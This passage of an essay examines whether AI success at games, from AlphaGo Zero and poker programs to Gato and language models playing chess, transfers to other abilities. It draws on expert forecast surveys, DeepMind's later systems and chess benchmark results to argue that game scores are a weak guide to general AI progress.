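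Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, granted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, but pointed out that it had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger, using a simple design from a single laboratory. In two years Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional on even terms to being so far ahead that DeepMind was losing interest in the contest. This had happened without AI self-improvement, which Yudkowsky had expected to drive a takeoff. He conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but argued that anyone who relied on that difference was assuming that knowledge of the wider world is very hard for a machine to absorb quickly. They should state that assumption, he wrote, and watch for evidence against it.

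Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman results on particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He argued that most useful software combines such tools in complicated ways and that managing the complexity is the main work, so one more tool was little evidence of whether a few would ever be enough. He wanted evidence from systems that are both strong and broad. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also said that examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improve a system's performance could change his mind.

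On the evidence available in 2017, Hanson had the stronger argument, because one program for one kind of game could not show how much complexity a broad system needs. The later evidence is mixed. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo noted that much of the essay also fitted the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard design with a great deal of computation beat more specialised programs. The breadth of those models counts against Hanson's view that a broad system needs many separate parts. But they got that breadth from accumulated human writing, the kind of resource AlphaGo Zero had done without. The speed of the jump in Go may also be a poor guide to progress elsewhere, since few companies had been competing to build Go programs, and a crowded industry leaves fewer large gains for any one laboratory to make.

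### The descendants DeepMind claims

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, hoped that "similar techniques" would work on other structured problems, and named protein folding first. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now says that they did. His article for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), presents AlphaGo as the start of the work that led to AlphaFold, AlphaProof and the company's general models. The technical papers support some of these links much better than others.

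AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, is the strongest candidate for a method built for games that worked elsewhere. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats a proof as something like a game in which the position is what remains to be proved and a move is a proof step. As in AlphaZero, a network suggests moves and estimates how hard the position is, a tree search looks ahead, and the network learns from the results.

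The methods also had to change for mathematics. Mathematics has no single starting position like Go's empty board, so the team used a language model to turn about a million problems into some 80 million formal ones. The number of possible steps in a proof is unlimited, so the program samples a few. The team also went back to using human knowledge. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs.

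At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, though it took days and contestants have hours. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score. The method thus transferred from board games to a field that shares their most helpful feature, which is that success can be judged without error. Hubert and colleagues also list systems related to AlphaZero that found faster algorithms for sorting and for matrix multiplication, so Chollet's remark that the method had not moved beyond board games no longer holds.

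AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, is more famous but much less closely related to game-playing systems. In a blind test in 2020 its median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained mainly on structures that biologists had already worked out by experiment. The network compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives and outputs the positions of its atoms directly. It has no opponent, self-play or tree search. It most resembles game-playing systems in a stage where it trains on its own most confident predictions, which Jumper and colleagues trace to earlier work on learning from unlabelled data.

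In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis describes AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as both learning which few of an astronomical number of possibilities are plausible. The analogy is fair, but general enough to fit many successful uses of machine learning. AlphaGo's demonstrable contributions to AlphaFold 2 were people and confidence. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, co-authored the AlphaFold 2 paper. AlphaFold 2 also fits poorly with Sutton's argument, because its designers built physical and biological knowledge into the network.

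Hassabis also writes that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general model, use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that an advanced version of its Deep Think mode reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad with "an approach inspired by AlphaGo". He does not specify the techniques or the approach, so these claims are hard to test. He is more precise about what he looks for in a problem: a huge space of combinations, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective. Chess and Go meet all three criteria, so success in them is strongest as evidence about other problems that meet them.

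He also concedes that DeepMind's scientific models are "highly specialized". He sees a glimpse of creativity in Move 37, a move against Lee Sedol that commentators first took for a mistake. But he writes that true invention will require an AI to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than find a new strategy within it.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to two video games that are closer to real-world conditions, with hidden information, continuous action and thousands of decisions per match. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. The rules limited the match to a small pool of characters and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals 5–0 each in matches announced in January 2019, but it played only one of the game's three factions,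 on one map, and could see all visible parts of the map at once. A later version played all three factions through a camera view like a human player's and ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. It learned first by imitating human games, then by playing against a league of other versions of itself for 44 days.

OpenAI reused the training software and algorithm from OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 program, to teach a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization, limits how far each update can change a program's behaviour. OpenAI later used it to train language models on human ratings of their answers, including the model behind the first ChatGPT. However, OpenAI had published the algorithm in 2017, before OpenAI Five, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI Five showed that it still worked at a very large scale. AlphaStar's influence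 is harder to trace, apart from a set of recorded games for research on learning without live play.

### Poker and the value of thinking time

The methods that won at poker were developed separately from AlphaGo's and are based on regret minimisation. After each round, the program calculates how much better it would have done with each alternative action. It adds this "regret" to a running total for that action, then picks its next action with probabilities proportional to the positive totals. Suppose it plays rock against paper in rock-paper-scissors and loses a point. Paper would have drawn, a regret of 1, and scissors would have won, a regret of 2. In the next round it plays paper with probability one-third and scissors with probability two-thirds. If two copies play each other for long enough, their average play approaches one-third each of rock, paper and scissors, which no opponent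 can exploit.

Counterfactual regret minimization applies the same rule at every decision in a game with hidden cards. It weights each regret by how likely chance and the other players were to lead to that decision. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches one that cannot lose in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

No-limit poker has too many situations to treat one by one, so early programs solved a simplified version in advance and then played almost instantly. In 2015 one of these, Claudico, lost to four professionals by about 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed that the humans, unlike the program, stopped to think over hard decisions. He and his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, built Libratus, which computed a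 more detailed strategy for the later part of each hand during play. In January 2017 Libratus beat four professionals by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands.

Pluribus extended this to six-player poker, where the guarantee against losing no longer holds. In 2019 it played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals and won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. That margin is less certain, with a standard error about half its size. Training it before play would have cost around $150 on rented computers, which is evidence against the idea that game wins only reflect large budgets.

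Brown has since said that giving a poker program about 20 seconds to search helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The figure is presumably an extrapolation, since nobody trained a poker model of that size, but search also made a large difference in Go. It raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 Elo points, from below AlphaGo Fan's to far above any human's.

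### From Cicero to reasoning models

Brown then worked at Meta on Cicero, a program for Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Self-play alone was not enough, because copies of a program can settle on conventions that human allies do not share. Cicero's planning component predicted each player's moves using a form of regret minimisation that kept the predictions close to human behaviour. It then chose moves for Cicero and its partners. A language model turned those plans into messages, and filters removed messages that made no sense or revealed too much. In 40 anonymous online games in 2022, Cicero scored 25.8 percent on average, more than double its opponents' 12.4 percent, and ranked in the top tenth of players who played more than once. Poker methods had carried over to a game that depends on language, with the help of a language model and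 many human games.

In 2023 Brown moved to OpenAI, saying he wanted to make the methods from his work on games truly general. In September 2024 the company released o1, a language model he helped develop. It was trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time to reason before answering, much as performance had in poker.

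One researcher's move from poker to reasoning models, and his reason for it, are well documented, but the technical link is weaker. When the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it reported that it had tried an AlphaZero-style tree search without success. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, and the team could not train a reliable network to judge unfinished reasoning. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did work, raising an early version, R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 71 percent on a mathematics competition. R1-Zero and AlphaZero both learned by trial and error with a reliable way to check results, but R1 relies on neither regret minimisation nor tree search.

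Reasoning models also grew out of research outside games. In 2022, researchers at Google found that language models solved more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. Someone might well have trained models to do this at length without the example of poker. But Brown and his colleagues had already measured in games how much thinking time could improve play, which gave them a reason to pursue the idea before the evidence from language models was available.

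## Whether game skill and other abilities advance together

A method developed for games can work elsewhere, as AlphaZero's did in formal mathematics, even if game wins are a poor measure of how fast AI is improving in other areas. Using game wins to judge the general pace of progress assumes that game skill and other abilities improve together. Evidence on this assumption comes from the order in which machines mastered different tasks and from how well a single system does at games and at other tasks.

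### What researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers conducted in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The survey asked when 32 specific tasks would become feasible for AI. It received 352 replies, from 21 percent of those invited, and each task went to a random subset of at least 24 respondents. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, whether or not any laboratory did.

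The medians below come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Some respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach an even chance of success, while others estimated the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. The ten-year forecast period ended in mid-2026.

| Task | Years to an even chance | Chance within ten years | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
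| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 |
| Beat the best humans on new levels of Angry Birds | 4 | 90% | No well-known success |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, given video of the screen | 5 | 70% | AlphaStar came close in 2019, without using video |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 8.5 | 10% | No well-known success |
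| Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games | 10 | 50% | Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 57 games in 2020 |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes' play | 10 | 25% | Not clearly met |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 10 | 50% | Met in 2021 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 | 5% | Met in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | 50 | 5% | Difficulty met in 2026; choice of theorems arguable |

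The respondents thus expected every game on this list within about ten years, and the two mathematical tasks a generation or more later.

### How the forecasts turned out

Patrick Levermore (2023) scored the survey when it was six and a half years old. He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, against about 9 that the experts had expected. He also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average of

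(p − o)²,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected everything 1.5 times later (about 0.26) or 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

So the experts were about right on the overall pace, but Levermore found that games and robotics had progressed more slowly than they expected, and text and coding faster. His table lists seven tasks that involved playing a game. Based on the probabilities he assigned from the survey, AI would have been expected to meet roughly 2.7 of them, but it had met only one, poker. It had met four of the six tasks that involved writing code, answering questions or writing prose, where the expected number was roughly 1.0.

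Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with new respondents, and they did much worse. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks they expected AI to master soonest and the ones it did. Their median date for AI winning the World Series of Poker was 2027, although Pluribus had beaten professionals three years before the survey. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still had not done so when Alexander wrote. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date became three years later. Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, in which case part of the first group's accuracy was luck.

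Judgments of a program's skill can depend on whether one looks at its average score or its score on every game. *Agent57* introduced the first deep reinforcement learning program to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games that researchers commonly use. Earlier programs had reached high averages but failed badly on a few hard games. Google DeepMind (2020) illustrated the problem with two imaginary programs on a scale where an average human scores 100. One averages 240 but scores zero on its worst games. The other scores 150 on every game, so its ability is more general even though its average is lower.

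Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, concluded that the survey's Atari task was probably feasible already, about six years ahead of the median forecast. Hundreds of Atari games exist, but researchers had picked 50 of the 57 benchmark games at random from a list of 123 suitable ones, so she thought a program that could play these could probably learn the rest without much more work. Three years later, Levermore marked the same task as unmet. The two probably disagree because he counted a milestone only if someone had publicly achieved it, and nobody had publicly beaten professional testers at every Atari game. Grace's reading is closer to what the survey asked. A program that succeeded at all 50 randomly chosen games could still fail at about one in twenty of the others, but a laboratory with a year to spare could work on those.

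The same allowance applies to StarCraft and Angry Birds, which are late mostly because people lost interest in them. AlphaStar received lists of the units in view instead of video, and it did not show that it could beat the very best players half the time. DeepMind then moved on to other work. No large laboratory seems to have made a serious attempt at Angry Birds, and one could very likely succeed within a year today.

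Lack of interest is a weaker explanation for slow progress on the remaining two game tasks. The survey put Lee Sedol's lifetime total at about 50,000 games, roughly a hundredth of what AlphaGo Zero played in its three days of training. Playing an unfamiliar game after ten minutes also requires fast learning, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. The closest current test is ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, language models were still far below the human level on it unless they had an added procedure for working out the rules. Some of the game tasks with the slowest progress are therefore ones where a program cannot make up for slow learning with more practice.

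AI has progressed faster in mathematics than the survey forecast. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90. This came nine years after the survey, compared with the forecast of 35. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The month before, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. People had posed both problems, whereas the survey also required the machine to come up with the theorems. But the results are far more difficult than the survey's standard of "publishable in top mathematics journals" required.

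The expected order was therefore largely reversed, although poker did come first and Atari came early. Someone in 2020 who concluded that research mathematics must be many decades away because AI had not yet beaten the best StarCraft players would have been badly wrong. Language models account for much of the reversal. They learned from human writing and then from problems with checkable answers, and neither kind of training required AI to master all the listed games first.

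### Gato: one network for games and other tasks

Programs that each do one task cannot show whether the abilities depend on one another. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network of about 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had learned 604 tasks. With the same parameters it played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It converted text, images, joystick presses and joint movements into one kind of sequence and learned to predict the next item, as a language model does with words.

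Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on 450 of the 604 tasks. The experts were mostly specialist programs whose behaviour it had learned to imitate, so the figure measures how well one network could reproduce many existing skills. Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, but DeepMind's specialist programs were still better.

A general system in Brundage's sense should also carry what it learns from one task to another. DeepMind tested this by giving Gato a limited number of examples of each of four tasks held out of its training data. Earlier training on other tasks helped in some cases, but it gave no benefit on the Atari game Boxing, perhaps because Atari games look so different from one another. The evidence for transfer was therefore weakest among the classic games in Gato's training.

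Nando de Freitas, one of the DeepMind researchers on Gato, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He meant that the remaining work on general AI was to make models like Gato bigger, safer and more efficient, with better memory and more kinds of data. Gary Marcus replied that scaling had not made existing models reliable and that Gato had the same faults. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that the field still lacked some basic concepts.

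De Freitas was more right about scale than his critics expected, since much larger networks did become far more general. But Gato's scores gave little support for that prediction at the time. The systems that came closest to his description also got most of their breadth from training on text, not on hundreds of game and robot tasks.

### Chess without a chess program

Language models make a better test, because developers don't design them mainly to play games. In September 2023, users found that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model for continuing text, could play chess at a rating of about 1800. They gave it the moves so far in standard notation and let it write the next one. OpenAI's chat models, including the generally more capable GPT-4, often played worse.

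The skill most likely came from training data. OpenAI researchers later disclosed that GPT-4's training data included records of chess games, restricted to players rated 1800 or higher. If GPT-3.5's data was similar, the model had been trained to continue game records in the style of such players. A chat model has to do this within a conversation, and its training data contains far fewer games in that form. The difference in chess skill between the two models was therefore a poor guide to which was more capable in general.

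In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models with less of this kind of help. At each turn a model could ask for the board, ask for the legal moves, or make a move, but it saw no record of the game so far. The first opponent chose its moves at random. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7 percent of their games by checkmate on average, and lost 72 percent by failing to follow the instructions. Reasoning models won 45 percent.

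The best of them then played a chess engine set to various low levels. OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, was rated 758, a little above the chess.com average of 611. A player making random moves was rated −122 on the same scale.

Small changes in the set-up changed the scores a lot. The table shows scores over 30 games against the random player, where 50 means as many wins as losses.

| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini (low effort) | o4-mini (low effort) |
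|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board in FEN, a compact text notation | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board and legal moves supplied, so the model only has to move | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board in FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |

Changing only the notation used to show the board took o4-mini from winning unreliably to winning almost every game. The standard test therefore measured, in large part, whether a model could handle the format.

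Illegal moves distort ratings even more. Suppose a model chooses a legal move 98.3 percent of the time and forfeits on its first illegal one. Its chance of getting through 40 moves without a forfeit is 0.983^40, or about 50 percent. If its chess is otherwise good enough to score 76 percent against some opponent, it will score 38 percent. Under the Elo formula, its rating falls from 200 points above the opponent's to about 85 below. An illegal move about once in sixty turns lowers its rating by almost 300 points, although its ability to choose between legal moves hasn't changed.

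### From Game Arena to the newest models

The same weakness appeared publicly in August 2025, when Kaggle, Google's data-science competition platform, opened its Game Arena with a chess tournament for eight general models. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, lost all four games of its first match because it could not produce legal moves. OpenAI's o3 won the tournament, beating xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, commented on the games and estimated o3's rating at around 1200.

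In February 2026 Kaggle added two-player poker and Werewolf, a conversational game of bluffing and accusation. Google reported at the time that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ratings. The new games matter because a model that evaluates chess positions well may still be poor at playing with hidden cards or at telling when another player is lying.

Models' chess ratings have since risen considerably. By late 2026, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public ranking, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (medium setting) at 2243 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2178. Ratings on Lichess, a chess website, tend to be higher than the international federation's. The ranking converts 2243 to about 2132 on the federation's scale, which would be the level of a strong club player. The estimate is based on 13 games and has a margin of about 200 points either way. Both models chose legal moves at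 least 99.7 percent of the time.

These ratings cannot be compared directly with o3's 758, because the opponents, instructions and scale all differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating differs by 1,000 points between the Lichess-based ranking and another 2026 test, which rated it at 1149. That gap is larger than most differences between models on either list. In the other test, models lost track of the board and forfeited games through illegal moves. The Lichess-based ranking allows a second attempt and shows the model the moves played so far, as well as the board.

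Illegal moves and prompt format thus explain much, but not all, of why language models once looked so weak at chess. Even at the higher rating, Gemini 4 Carbon is far below Stockfish, which is rated above 3500 on the scale that computer-chess testers use. Most of the remaining gap is due to specialised practice, which a general model gets very little of.

Specialised training can also make a small model look better than a larger one. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a network with 25 million parameters, on 13.4 million chess positions, nearly all from puzzles, each paired with the best move. KinGPT found a correct move in 85 percent of positions from puzzles with a forced checkmate in one to three moves. ChessGPT, a language model over 100 times larger and trained on chess games and writing about chess, found one in 28 percent. On a wider range of puzzles,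 KinGPT scored 70 percent and another chess-trained model with 4 billion parameters scored 54 percent, though the two were not tested on exactly the same puzzles.

KinGPT can only choose chess moves. A version trained on about 55,000 positions from full games instead of puzzles found the right move only 2 percent of the time and often failed to produce a legal one. That version also had much less training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the type of position mattered. Still, Tang's results are good evidence that a model can score high on puzzles by matching familiar patterns. They give little support to the broader "understanding" that some developers had inferred from the scores of their chess-trained models.

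### A score can rank models and still misstate their level

Among general models, chess skill seems to rise with other abilities. Kolasani and colleagues compared the models' chess ratings with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and found a correlation of 0.686, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The reported p-value of 0.089 implies that only seven models were compared. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.95.

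Broader data makes it more believable that chess skill and other abilities improve together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs a set of chess puzzles alongside tests of mathematics, science and coding. It has found that scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together across models, and that one common factor accounts for much of the variation. Larger models with better training usually improve at many things at once, so their chess should improve too. Kolasani and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort improved play, as it does in mathematics and programming.

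Correlation, however, only measures whether two sets of scores move together. If X is a chess rating and Y a programming score, then for any number a and any positive number b,

correlation(a + bX, Y) = correlation(X, Y).

Subtracting 1,000 points from every model's chess rating would leave the 0.686 correlation unchanged, so it could hold even if every model were an expert programmer and a novice at chess. This was roughly the case in 2025, when o3 played chess like an average online player while language models were outscoring most human entrants in programming contests. A forecaster who judged o3's general ability by its chess rating would have badly underestimated it.

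The relation between chess skill and other abilities also depends on which systems one compares. Stockfish and KinGPT would fall far from the trend line, since both play chess well but cannot write code. A chess score is useful for comparing general models whose training included similar amounts of chess, but it becomes much less useful once a developer starts training a model to play chess.
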